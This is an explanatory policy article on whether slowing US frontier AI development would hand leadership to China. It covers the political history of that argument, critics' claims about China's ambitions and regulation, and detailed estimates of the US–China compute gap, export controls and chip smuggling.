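# Arguments that a US slowdown on frontier AI would not cede leadership to China

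## What does it mean to say that slowing down would hand AI to China?

The usual reply to proposals to regulate or slow the most advanced AI work in the United States is that China would take the lead. American executives and politicians of both parties have made this argument, the China objection for short, since about 2018. In September 2026 it was the Trump administration's main public reason for refusing a slowdown. Critics of the objection answer that China is short of computing power, wary of unreliable systems and strict in regulating AI, and that Chinese developers mostly follow American ones.

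Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building the next ones. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do much of that work. A developer trains a frontier model by running an enormous computation on specialised chips, and needs more chips to run the finished model for users. This computing power is called compute. Since October 2022, the US government has used export controls to restrict the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

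A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the speed of frontier development, from a modest delay to a full stop. A pause is a full stop, in which developers train no models more capable than existing ones for a set time or until some condition is met. Pacing, the term used in the 2026 debate, means running frontier research below full speed while continuing to develop and deploy AI. Regulation may involve none of these. A law that makes companies publish their safety tests might delay them by a few days, but a rule that holds back every new model for six months is a slowdown, whatever it is called. The objection that slowing down would hand AI to China has its full force only if the US slows down alone, rather than under an agreement that also binds China.

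### The premises

The objection needs four things to be true:

1. China is close behind the United States.
2. China would keep going while the United States slowed.
3. The slowdown would be large enough to use up the American lead.
4. Whoever leads gains something lasting.

Simple arithmetic connects the first three. Suppose, for illustration, that China trails by nine months and that both countries normally advance at the same speed. If American developers work at half speed for a year, they make six months of progress instead of twelve, and the gap shrinks to three months. In general, running at a fraction *s* of normal speed for *T* months shrinks the lead by (1 − *s*) × *T* months, and China passes the US only if that reduction exceeds the initial lead. At 80 per cent of normal speed, the US would lose one month of its lead every five months, compared with one every month under a full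 pause.

Someone can therefore accept a longer slowdown if they think China is more than nine months behind, or a short one even if they think China is close. The formula also assumes that China's speed does not depend on America's, which is doubtful if Chinese developers make much of their progress by reproducing American advances. In that case, slowing the US would also slow China, and the formula overstates how much of its lead the US would lose. China might also slow down for its own reasons or because it had signed an agreement. These points do not fully answer the objection. If the US lead fell from nine months to three, the US would still be ahead, but with less room for error in estimating where China stands.

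The premise about lasting gains concerns what the lead is worth. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), reject this premise because AI competition, unlike a race, has no finish line. They argue that unless the United States conquered or permanently disabled China, it could stay ahead only for a while, because knowledge about AI leaks. Their best example is o1, a model OpenAI released in September 2024 that worked through problems at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods, but rivals learned from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1, four months later.

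Leakage can also support the case against a slowdown, though. If a rival can reproduce a major advance in four months, the lead brings little advantage, but it is also short enough that a six-month pause could erase it. Arbel and Tokson themselves point to technologies where leads have lasted for decades, such as stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. They attribute those leads to factories, capital and know-how that nobody can copy from a paper.

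Arbel and Tokson also consider the best argument for a lasting lead, which is that AI systems could speed up the building of their own successors. If this process, called recursive self-improvement, compounds, a country that enters it a few months early could gain a permanent lead. They doubt it will compound, because returns in most technologies diminish and because hardware and electricity would become the bottleneck. That is a reasonable guess, but the process has little history to judge it by, and a reader who guesses differently will find even a brief loss of the lead alarming.

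### What "leadership" means

People who talk about leading in AI may mean having the best model, the most compute, or the most users. The first meaning dominated in the Biden White House. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, senior officials came to fear that whichever country first built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, would gain irreversible dominance. They thought they could use chips to hold China back.

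Several of Donald Trump's advisers rejected the idea that AGI was near. They measured victory by diffusion, meaning the spread of a technology through the whole economy and, as they used the word, through the world. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack". Leadership can also mean leadership in compute, which rests on chip design, factories, data centres and power stations. Arbel and Tokson think a durable American advantage would have to come from these.

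A country can be behind in one of these respects and ahead in another. Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes JPMorgan analysts who judged that the US still led in capability while China competed aggressively on cost, openness and distribution. The commentator Elliot Leavy says China already leads in open-weight models, which anyone may download and modify. As evidence, Leavy (2026), *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, cites three billion downloads of the Chinese model family Qwen in six months.

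A slowdown in training new models would first reduce the US lead in capability. It would not by itself remove any American data centres, and its effect on worldwide use would depend on how much customers care about having the very best model rather than a cheap one. Leavy nevertheless argues that Anthropic's plan would endanger both of the ways to win, which he says are owning the open-weight model on which everyone else builds and reaching superintelligence first. Rules that rely on tests before release and on an owner who can withdraw a model if something goes wrong do not suit a model that strangers have already copied. This is a serious objection to the design of the rules, and it would hold even if they did not slow frontier research at all.

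The administration's position has an odd implication. If winning means getting the world to use American technology, then reaching the next breakthrough first matters less, and slower frontier research should worry Trump's advisers less than it would have worried Biden's.

### The objection in US politics, 2018 to 2026

American alarm about an AI race dates largely from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer recounts that in the same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

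In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was found to have obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if Congress restricted American innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Altman gave senators a milder warning in May 2023. He asked them to license the most powerful models, but cautioned that rules that slowed American industry too much could let China or someone else move faster.

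In 2024, opponents of California's SB 1047 used the argument even against a regulation that would have caused at most a small delay. The bill would have required companies to test their powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

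By 2025 the objection was close to official doctrine. The White House opened its AI Action Plan by stating that the country was in a race for global dominance, and Vice President JD Vance said he worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Democrats used similar language. Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, warned that falling behind China on AI would mean falling behind militarily, economically and scientifically.

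Uses of this argument were most concentrated in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Reporters asked Trump about the idea the next day. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He accepted that there could be guardrails but named none.

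Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, was asked about regulation on CNN that same Sunday and answered that "China will overlap us", as Murphy (2026) reported in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. He narrowed the claim two days later. According to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), he ruled out a moratorium, saying that America would lose its edge and that national security would be endangered, but he favoured independent auditors and more transparency from developers. His later objection applies to a pause but still allows a good deal of regulation.

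Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on AI talks with Beijing, had been making the case for months. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) covers remarks he made in June. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that he told an audience at a Breitbart event in early September that nothing else would matter if China pulled away on AI. Yet on 16 September, while the administration was flatly rejecting any slowdown, he said he was open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*).

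Both men also accepted that companies could slow down voluntarily, which fits badly with the objection. Johnson said of the AI companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should." Bessent told CNBC that the laboratories "can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). If slower American research hands the lead to China, it does so whether Congress or a company's own board orders the slowdown. Bessent said he was worried about liability and did not want the government to take over responsibility for what the companies build. That is a coherent reason to refuse a mandate, but it is unrelated to China.

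Companies that cite competition with China also have money at stake. Transformer found that OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it to support every request, including looser copyright rules for training data. The chipmaker Nvidia has argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world, and so wants weaker export controls. Anthropic cites the same rivalry but wants tighter controls. Transformer has a stake too, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for work on catastrophic risks, a connection Transformer discloses.

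The fear behind the argument can be sincere even when people use the argument for commercial purposes. Amodei, who proposed slowing down, shares the fear. According to Qi, Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down too.

### The case at full strength

Someone can make this objection without being certain that China would win. Nobody in Washington knows exactly how far behind Chinese developers are, and the government would have to choose the length of a slowdown before finding out. Beijing could promise restraint and keep training models in data centres that no foreign inspector enters. If recursive self-improvement began during the slowdown, the United States might be unable to recover its position, and an authoritarian government would hold the most powerful military and economic technology in the world. On this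 view, even a modest probability of that outcome is reason enough not to slow down, just as a country maintains defences against an attack it thinks unlikely.

The argument has merit, but it covers only one of the two irreversible losses at stake. The other is loss of control. Advocates of a slowdown fear that developers will build systems nobody can control, and then it would not much matter whose laboratory did it first. Arbel and Tokson describe the pursuit of superintelligence under present conditions as "a race toward a brick wall". Anyone defending the objection therefore has to hold that falling behind China is the greater danger, or that American developers can go fast and still be careful. The answer may also depend on the length of the slowdown, since three weeks of extra testing would risk very little of the American lead, while a two-year pause made alone could risk all of it.

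## Who disagrees, and what exactly do they claim?

Critics of the China objection reach three conclusions. The most modest is that ordinary safety rules, such as compulsory testing or outside audits, would barely weaken the United States in its competition with China. A bolder conclusion is that the country could delay its frontier models by many months without losing its lead. Other critics say there is no race to AGI, usually because they think China is not trying to get there first.

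Each conclusion needs different evidence. Someone defending audits only has to show that China could not exploit a short delay. Someone defending a slowdown has to say how long it would last and compare that with the American lead. Someone denying that there is a race has to show what Chinese leaders and companies want, which is weak evidence of how far behind they are.

### The Foreign Affairs essay of 2023

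Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023) that regulating AI would not hand the lead to China. They were answering people such as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had said in 2021 that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation". Toner worked at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University.

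Toner and colleagues first argued that hype had hidden the weakness of Chinese models. Chinese researchers had told them that the country's large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. When the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released WuDao 2.0 in 2021, Forbes was impressed that it had ten times as many parameters, the internal numbers that determine how a model processes information, as OpenAI's GPT-3. But the count was inflated because WuDao combined the predictions of several models, and more parameters do not by themselves make a better system. The search company Baidu launched its Ernie Bot with prerecorded demonstrations, and users later found that it made mistakes in basic maths and translation.

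The estimate of two or three years was rough. In an interview published the same month, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* (2023), Ding gave a shorter figure, saying that Chinese laboratories had matched GPT-3's benchmark scores about one and a half to two years after its release. The difference matters a great deal to someone planning a two-year pause, though hardly at all to someone deciding whether to require audits.

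Toner and colleagues also argued that Chinese developers made much of their progress by reproducing and adjusting research from abroad. They compared China to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, and inferred that its efforts would probably slow if innovation slackened elsewhere. In his interview, Ding gave the example of InstructGPT, a method OpenAI used to make GPT-3 more useful by training it further on people's judgments of its answers. He had reviewed 26 language models from Chinese laboratories, covering 2020 to 2022, and had seen nothing like it.

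Among the Chinese language models Toner and colleagues studied, 17 used chips from the American company Nvidia and only three used Chinese-made ones. One of those three, Huawei's PanGu-α, appeared to have used much less compute than was recommended. However, they noted that Chinese groups could still legally rent the best American chips from cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft.

Their last argument was that Chinese developers already worked under stricter rules than American ones. Regulations in force since January 2023 required companies to "dispel rumors" that people spread with their products. A draft regulation from April would have made developers verify the truth of their training data, which is very hard for text scraped from the web. Censorship made development harder still, because nobody knew how to stop a model from discussing forbidden subjects without making it less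 useful in general. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models were not allowed to count to ten, since eight and nine might recall the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. The evidence on regulation was the least settled, because Ding himself expected the government to soften the draft, and a year later he wrote that it had relaxed some provisions.

The three therefore concluded that Congress could safely regulate AI. They wanted legislation to enforce the risk-management frameworks the federal government had already drafted, and they listed questions still to be settled, including what role outside auditors should play and who should be liable when things go wrong. They doubted that such rules would slow American innovation at all. Even if they did, they wrote, China did not look ready to surge ahead. But they accepted that a crackdown that crippled the American industry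 while Chinese companies flourished would harm the United States, and they did not propose a pause. CSET's summary of the essay also presents it as a reply to fears about regulation.

The essay therefore supports the most modest of the three conclusions. Its facts describe 2023, and Chinese models, chips and rules have changed greatly since then. Only the slipstream comparison is directly relevant to a longer slowdown, because it implies that China's speed depends on America's.

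### Ding on diffusion

Ding also has a separate argument, which would hold even if Chinese laboratories were as inventive as American ones. He thinks Americans focus too much on who invents new technologies. In *China's AI Implementation Gap* (2024), he argues that great powers rise by spreading new technologies through their economies, and that inventing them matters much less.

The argument applies to what economists call general-purpose technologies, which keep improving for a long time, are used in many industries, and bring their full benefits only after those industries adapt to them. Electricity, for example, raised productivity once companies had reorganised their factories around it. Ding's main historical case is the United States between 1870 and 1914, which did not dominate the period's great inventions in electricity and chemicals. He argues that it grew faster than Britain and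 Germany because it was better at using machine tools and interchangeable parts in almost every industry.

Ding found China weak by that standard. In 2018 more than 85 per cent of American firms used cloud computing, through which most businesses would access AI, and the Chinese rate was less than half that. China ranked 83rd on an international index of access to information technology and its use, 67 places below the United States. Its pool of AI practitioners was less than half the size of the American one. About 400 American universities had at least one researcher who had published at a top AI conference, compared with about 100 in China. Ding used this low bar to estimate how many universities could train ordinary engineers to adapt an existing model to a particular job.

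China has spread some technologies very fast, including mobile payments and high-speed rail. Ding argues that mobile payments spread quickly because Chinese consumers had no entrenched credit card system to give up and a payment app requires no special skills. He expected AI in business to follow the slower course of cloud computing and industrial robots. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution*, reach a similar conclusion from the state of the Chinese economy, where they see weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices reinforcing one another.

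Most of Ding's figures predate ChatGPT and measure older technologies, and newer evidence on AI itself is less favourable to his argument. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a McKinsey survey in which 56 per cent of organisations in Greater China used AI, against 57 per cent in North America. Researchers at CSET, Toner's own institution, have written that China is outpacing the United States in spreading AI across its society. *How China Caught Up on AI* (Campbell 2026, in *Time*) presents adoption as China's great strength and possibly the key to its winning. Surveys like McKinsey's do not settle the matter, since an organisation may use AI without using it for anything important, but they make it hard to keep treating slow adoption as an established Chinese weakness.

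Ding's theory may be more useful to advocates of a slowdown than his evidence about China. If national power comes from using AI throughout the economy, the United States could stop training new models for a while and still gain a great deal by using its existing ones more widely. That would hold even if China were good at adoption too. The theory also implies that rules discouraging hospitals or manufacturers from using AI could do more harm than rules aimed at a few frontier laboratories. Ding does not draw these inferences himself.

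These arguments depend on AI changing the world slowly. In May 2026 Anthropic published a paper arguing that the next two years would decide the contest with China, and that a government that controlled a new model could deploy its abilities within weeks. Ding replied in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. He wrote that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He thought the record of earlier technologies suggested that AI would take ten years or more to have a marked effect on national power.

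Ding conceded that recursive self-improvement could make AI different, but he pointed to an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. They had to reorganise their jobs, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work. Ding argued that if three people had to adjust that much, a whole economy or army would need far longer.

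One of Ding's readers commented that his argument did not take recursive self-improvement seriously, and the criticism is fair. AI systems could speed up AI research after only a handful of laboratories had reorganised, long before most of the economy did. Ding's argument works well against people who measure leadership by diffusion, as several of Trump's advisers do, but much less well against those who fear that the first country to reach AGI will keep its lead permanently.

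### A race made in America?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at the University of Cambridge, questions whether the United States and China are in a race at all. He concludes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence, and to the lasting dominance it would bring, is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). In a 2026 paper with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, he traced how American technology companies had used the story in their lobbying.

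Liu's article in Transformer, which draws on that paper, gives the evidence about China. The country's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The government has made no concerted move to pool the country's compute, which a serious state effort to build AGI would require. Chinese companies also spend far less than American ones. Zhipu AI, one of the best-known Chinese developers, had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

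Several other writers take a similar view. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) adds in its headline that American companies are. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) is more carefully titled, since a country that is not racing to AGI may still compete hard over AI in other ways. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* makes a different claim, that neither country could achieve lasting dominance in technology, which could be true even if both were racing at full speed.

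Some of the evidence against this view comes from Liu's own article, which reports that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing AGI. The CSET researchers who praised China's record on adoption also reject the idea that it has lost interest in AGI. Both views can be true, because Chinese companies may have ambitions that the state does not share or fund.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as finding it plausible that AI will at some point let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely. But he objects that people are describing a race to that point before there is one, and may start it by doing so. If Beijing came to believe that Washington was seeking permanent dominance, it would have a good reason to race.

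This evidence suggests that Beijing is less likely to treat an American pause as its chance to reach AGI first. But a Chinese company that improved its models only to win customers would still eventually overtake American developers who had stopped.

### The Lawfare essays

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has run two essays that attack the decision to race. In the first, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that DeepSeek's R1 is a reason to cooperate with China, whereas many Americans concluded from it that the United States had to race harder. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. It may be rational to run if you start half a mile from the finish and your opponent has all ten miles to go. If you both start level, you would do much better to agree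 to cancel the race.

Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that AI has no finish line and that a bigger lead may bring ever bigger rewards. For example, an AI 5 per cent better than the rival's might make a country 5 per cent more likely to win a war, while one 10 per cent better might make it 20 per cent more likely. Game theorists say such a contest has momentum. Even so, Goldstein and Salib argue that two countries that are level have the least to gain from extra effort, because the first steps ahead are worth the least and the other side can match them. They propose a joint laboratory with one American and one Chinese chief executive, controlled equally by both governments. It would have to stay at the frontier so that both countries got the most powerful systems at about the same time.

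Their argument is for the two countries to act together, and it offers little support for the United States slowing down alone. In a contest with momentum, a country that slowed down alone from a tie would let its rival take the early steps and then the more valuable later ones. The argument is also hard to combine with the 2023 essay. Toner and colleagues reassured Americans that China was years behind, but in the footrace a large lead might be the very reason to keep running. Anyone using both arguments has to decide which one describes the present gap.

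Arbel and Tokson, whose essay appeared fourteen months later, think any lead will be temporary, so they value it as they would a lead in another competitive industry, as something worth having but not worth every sacrifice. They conclude that the government should regulate AI as it does medicines, cars or coal-fired power plants, by weighing costs against benefits. This argument does not rely on any estimate of Chinese strength. They add that racing also speeds up China's progress, because knowledge leaks.

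This takes them further than Toner and colleagues. They want governments to consider policies including "measured pacing of frontier development", which is a slowdown. They do not say how measured it should be, and they expect that development "would not stall". Their reasoning supports treating the loss of some lead as an ordinary drawback, but they do not estimate how large that drawback would be for a given slowdown.

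### From safe to regulate to safe to slow down

Opponents of regulation often cite the dangers of a long pause to argue against much smaller measures, as in the campaign against California's testing bill. Their critics can make a similar mistake by treating evidence that rules would cost little, or that China is not racing, as proof that the United States could slow down without losing its lead.

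After China released draft AI rules in April 2023, the columnist Ezra Klein wrote that they were much more restrictive than anything Western governments had in mind, and that they made him sceptical of talk of a race. *Fear not the Chinese bots* (2023), from Robert Wright's newsletter Nonzero, used Klein's point to answer people who opposed a moratorium on AI research because of China. But strict rules show only that Chinese developers are constrained too. Under a moratorium, American developers would make no progress on the research it covered, and Chinese developers could gain on them even while working slowly. Wright acknowledged part of this problem, that Beijing might be restricting companies while pushing ahead in government laboratories, and replied that central control tends to slow research.

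Wright had a better argument that did not depend on China's speed. He wrote that if hasty development threw American society into chaos while China stayed stable, America would have lost the competition anyway. This is a real reason to go more slowly, but it does not establish how much the country could safely slow down.

*Regulate or Compete?*, an online forum post, switches between the two claims within one sentence. It concludes that the American lead and the risks of AI are large enough to justify guardrails, "even if it stifles innovation". This conclusion is easy to accept for guardrails that cause a delay of a few days, but it does not follow for a long delay.

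Rendall and colleagues start from the observation that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and recommend that the United States improve safety through both unilateral and joint efforts. Their main reason is the danger of losing control of superintelligent systems, which would be just as great if China were racing. China's present attitude is weak support for acting alone, though, because it could change during a slowdown. Rendall and colleagues themselves warn that China may feel compelled to race if the belief that there is a race becomes widespread.

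The essayist Scott Alexander and the research group Forethought have tried to calculate how long the United States could slow down without losing its lead to China. The slipstream comparison is the part of the 2023 essay that matters most to such calculations, because they depend on how fast China would advance during the slowdown.

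## How short of computing power is China?

Calculations of how long the United States could slow down usually start from compute, because the gap between the two countries is wider there than in any other input to AI. If Chinese developers have far fewer chips, they may be unable to overtake American developers even if the Americans slow down. Of the critics' four claims, this one has the most evidence, but a change in US policy could also make it false more quickly than any of the others.

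### Why compute limits frontier AI

A training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. Developers also need compute beforehand for smaller experiments that show which training methods work. The largest training runs have grown quickly. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* reports that OpenAI used about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and cites expert estimates that a single frontier model could need millions by 2030.

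Better methods can make up for some missing chips, but Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the paper Ding objected to, argues that they cannot make up for many. Laboratories need compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods, and a laboratory with more chips gains more from each method it finds. Anthropic expects this advantage to compound as AI systems do more of the research. This reasoning is sound for any developer that has to discover its own methods, but weaker for one that can copy other developers' methods.

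Chinese researchers seem to have found ways to use less computing power. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese research shifted towards compressing models and running them more efficiently after the controls of October 2022. It also found that developers made more copies of open-source language-model projects to work on around major US policy announcements. Weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project for projects linked to China, compared with 0.012 for those linked to the United States. The timing fits a response to the controls, though Beijing was promoting open-source AI before they began.

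A strong Chinese model is poor evidence that China's shortage of computing power has ended. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that export controls affect a single training run less than a country's whole AI industry. A company may gather enough chips to train one impressive model and still lack the chips to run hundreds of experiments or serve millions of customers.

### The controls since 2022

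The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls. From October 2022, companies needed a federal licence to ship the most advanced chips to China, and officials would refuse it by default (Pensalwar, 2026, *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*). Nvidia responded by making weaker versions that stayed within the limits, including the H800, which DeepSeek used for R1. The US tightened the limits in 2023 and 2024. According to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, it also worked with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking machines, which made it harder for China to replace imported chips with its own.

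Since then the US has both tightened and loosened its controls. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the versions made for China, to approved Chinese customers, and the government negotiated a 25 per cent share of the revenue. In November 2026 his administration restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips they rent in data centres abroad.

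### Counting the gap

Estimates of the American advantage in computing power in late 2026 range from about 6 to 1 to 10 to 1. Parrack (2026) puts it at about 9 to 1 in Forethought's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gives roughly 10 to 1 between the five largest developers on each side and 8 to 1 between the two countries. The research firm Rhodium Group uses a gap of 6 to 7 times in *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December. The China analyst Dan Wang also uses a gap of 7 times in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

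These figures measure different things. Rhodium Group compares the chips installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. An American company's data centre in Norway is not counted for the United States, but chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia are counted for China. Chips that a Chinese firm rents in Texas count on both sides. Counting chips by owner would credit rented chips to the companies that own them, so China would appear to have less compute.

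Company figures can differ greatly from national ones. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. That could fit with IFP's tenfold ratio between the top five if one or two companies hold much of China's compute. The company ratio is more useful for predicting who will train the best model, because no single laboratory can use all of a country's chips. The national ratio is more useful for predicting how much AI each country could run. Parrack estimates that the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China if the two countries' models were equally good.

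Most of the uncertainty is about China's computing power. Analysts usually convert different chips into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip from 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented chips, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The conversion uses only processing speed, which ChinaTalk accepts because it has no better measure. A chip with a fast processor and slow memory may do much less useful work than the conversion suggests.

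If the United States has seven times ChinaTalk's central figure for China, it has just under 20 million H100-equivalents. The ratio would then be 11 to 1 if China has 1.8 million and 4 to 1 if China has 4.8 million. The difference between Rhodium Group's ratio of 6 and Parrack's 9 is therefore too small to matter, given how little anyone outside China knows about Chinese supply.

All these ratios compare stocks, the compute each country has at a given moment. Yearly additions can be far more lopsided. IFP's *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025) found that the United States could add 31 times as much compute as China in a year, or less than 4 times as much, depending on which chips Washington let Nvidia sell to China. Over time, the ratio of stocks moves towards the ratio of additions. If the United States has 70 units of compute and China has 10, and they add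 60 and 2, the American advantage rises from 7 times to almost 11. If China adds 15 instead, it falls to about 5. Because both countries are expanding so fast, a year or two of chip sales could change the ratio of stocks considerably.

### Where China gets its compute

Domestic production is the source of computing power that Washington can influence least, and it is still small. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is projected to produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The same percentages appear in CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which generously assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's output falls relative to Nvidia's even as the number of chips it makes doubles, because Nvidia's total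 computing power grows faster.

IFP is more pessimistic about Huawei. The Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, cites IFP's estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, about 1 to 2 per cent of the 6.89 million estimated for the United States. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, is weaker than Nvidia's H100. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, so figures for Huawei understate national production, but those companies would have to make many times as much as Huawei to change the conclusion.

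The main obstacles to China's production of AI chips are lithography and memory, according to CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026). Chinese factories cannot get the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and they cannot yet make large quantities of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle.

Lithography may be less of an obstacle than it seems. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC, China's main advanced chipmaker, could process 60,000 advanced silicon wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all its capacity for Huawei's AI processors, it could make tens of millions a year. SMIC also has to make phone chips and other products, and AI processors are of little use without memory. But if SemiAnalysis is right about the processors, a breakthrough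 in Chinese memory production could raise AI chip output much faster than the forecasts for Huawei suggest.

TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) reports that domestic products were on track to take nearly 90 per cent of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. Even that share can amount to very little computing power if the market is small. According to Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, China's top developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek, still rely mainly on Nvidia chips. They can do this while buying mostly Chinese chips at home because they also use older Nvidia chips and rent newer ones abroad.

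Chinese companies stockpiled some of those older chips before the rules tightened. They legally bought H800s and later H20s, which are weaker but good at running finished models. When Washington began to require licences for the H20, Nvidia had to write off billions of dollars of inventory. New controls cannot remove chips already in China, although those chips become less valuable as American developers install better ones.

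Licensed sales of the H200 could have added much more. In a separate analysis, IFP estimated that with access to chips of its generation, Chinese laboratories could match American training supercomputers at 50 per cent higher cost. But Beijing told its customs officers to block the H200, according to the newsletter AI Central. American conditions required the chips to stay inside China, while Beijing wanted companies to use Nvidia's products only in their overseas operations. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, confirmed in April 2026 that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. By August there were reports that Beijing might relent, though TrendForce still thought successful shipments highly uncertain.

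The Chinese government is therefore responsible for some of the shortage, because it has accepted less compute now to give its own chipmakers customers. It could reverse that decision if, for instance, an American slowdown made a quick increase in compute seem unusually valuable. The H200s would then arrive legally unless Washington had withdrawn the licences.

Chinese developers also have less money. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in one year. Removing every export control would not close this gap, though investors or the Chinese state could decide to close it.

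### Smuggling

Chinese buyers have also obtained many chips illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) drew on indictments and investigative reporting that pointed to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Since much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch AI estimated the true total at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, which would be roughly a third of China's compute.

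*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip industry, reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing a total of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, networking and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run roughly a million of them. That number is within Epoch AI's range, although the SemiAnalysis figure is more recent and newer chips would provide more compute for the same electricity.

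The public evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending, mainly because Taiwan records where it ships goods, while China records where they were made. If a server goes from Taiwan to China through Malaysia, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, so Nanos and colleagues used prices to identify AI servers. Servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and only AI servers are that expensive. On this basis, they found at least $11 billion of trade in AI servers in 2026.

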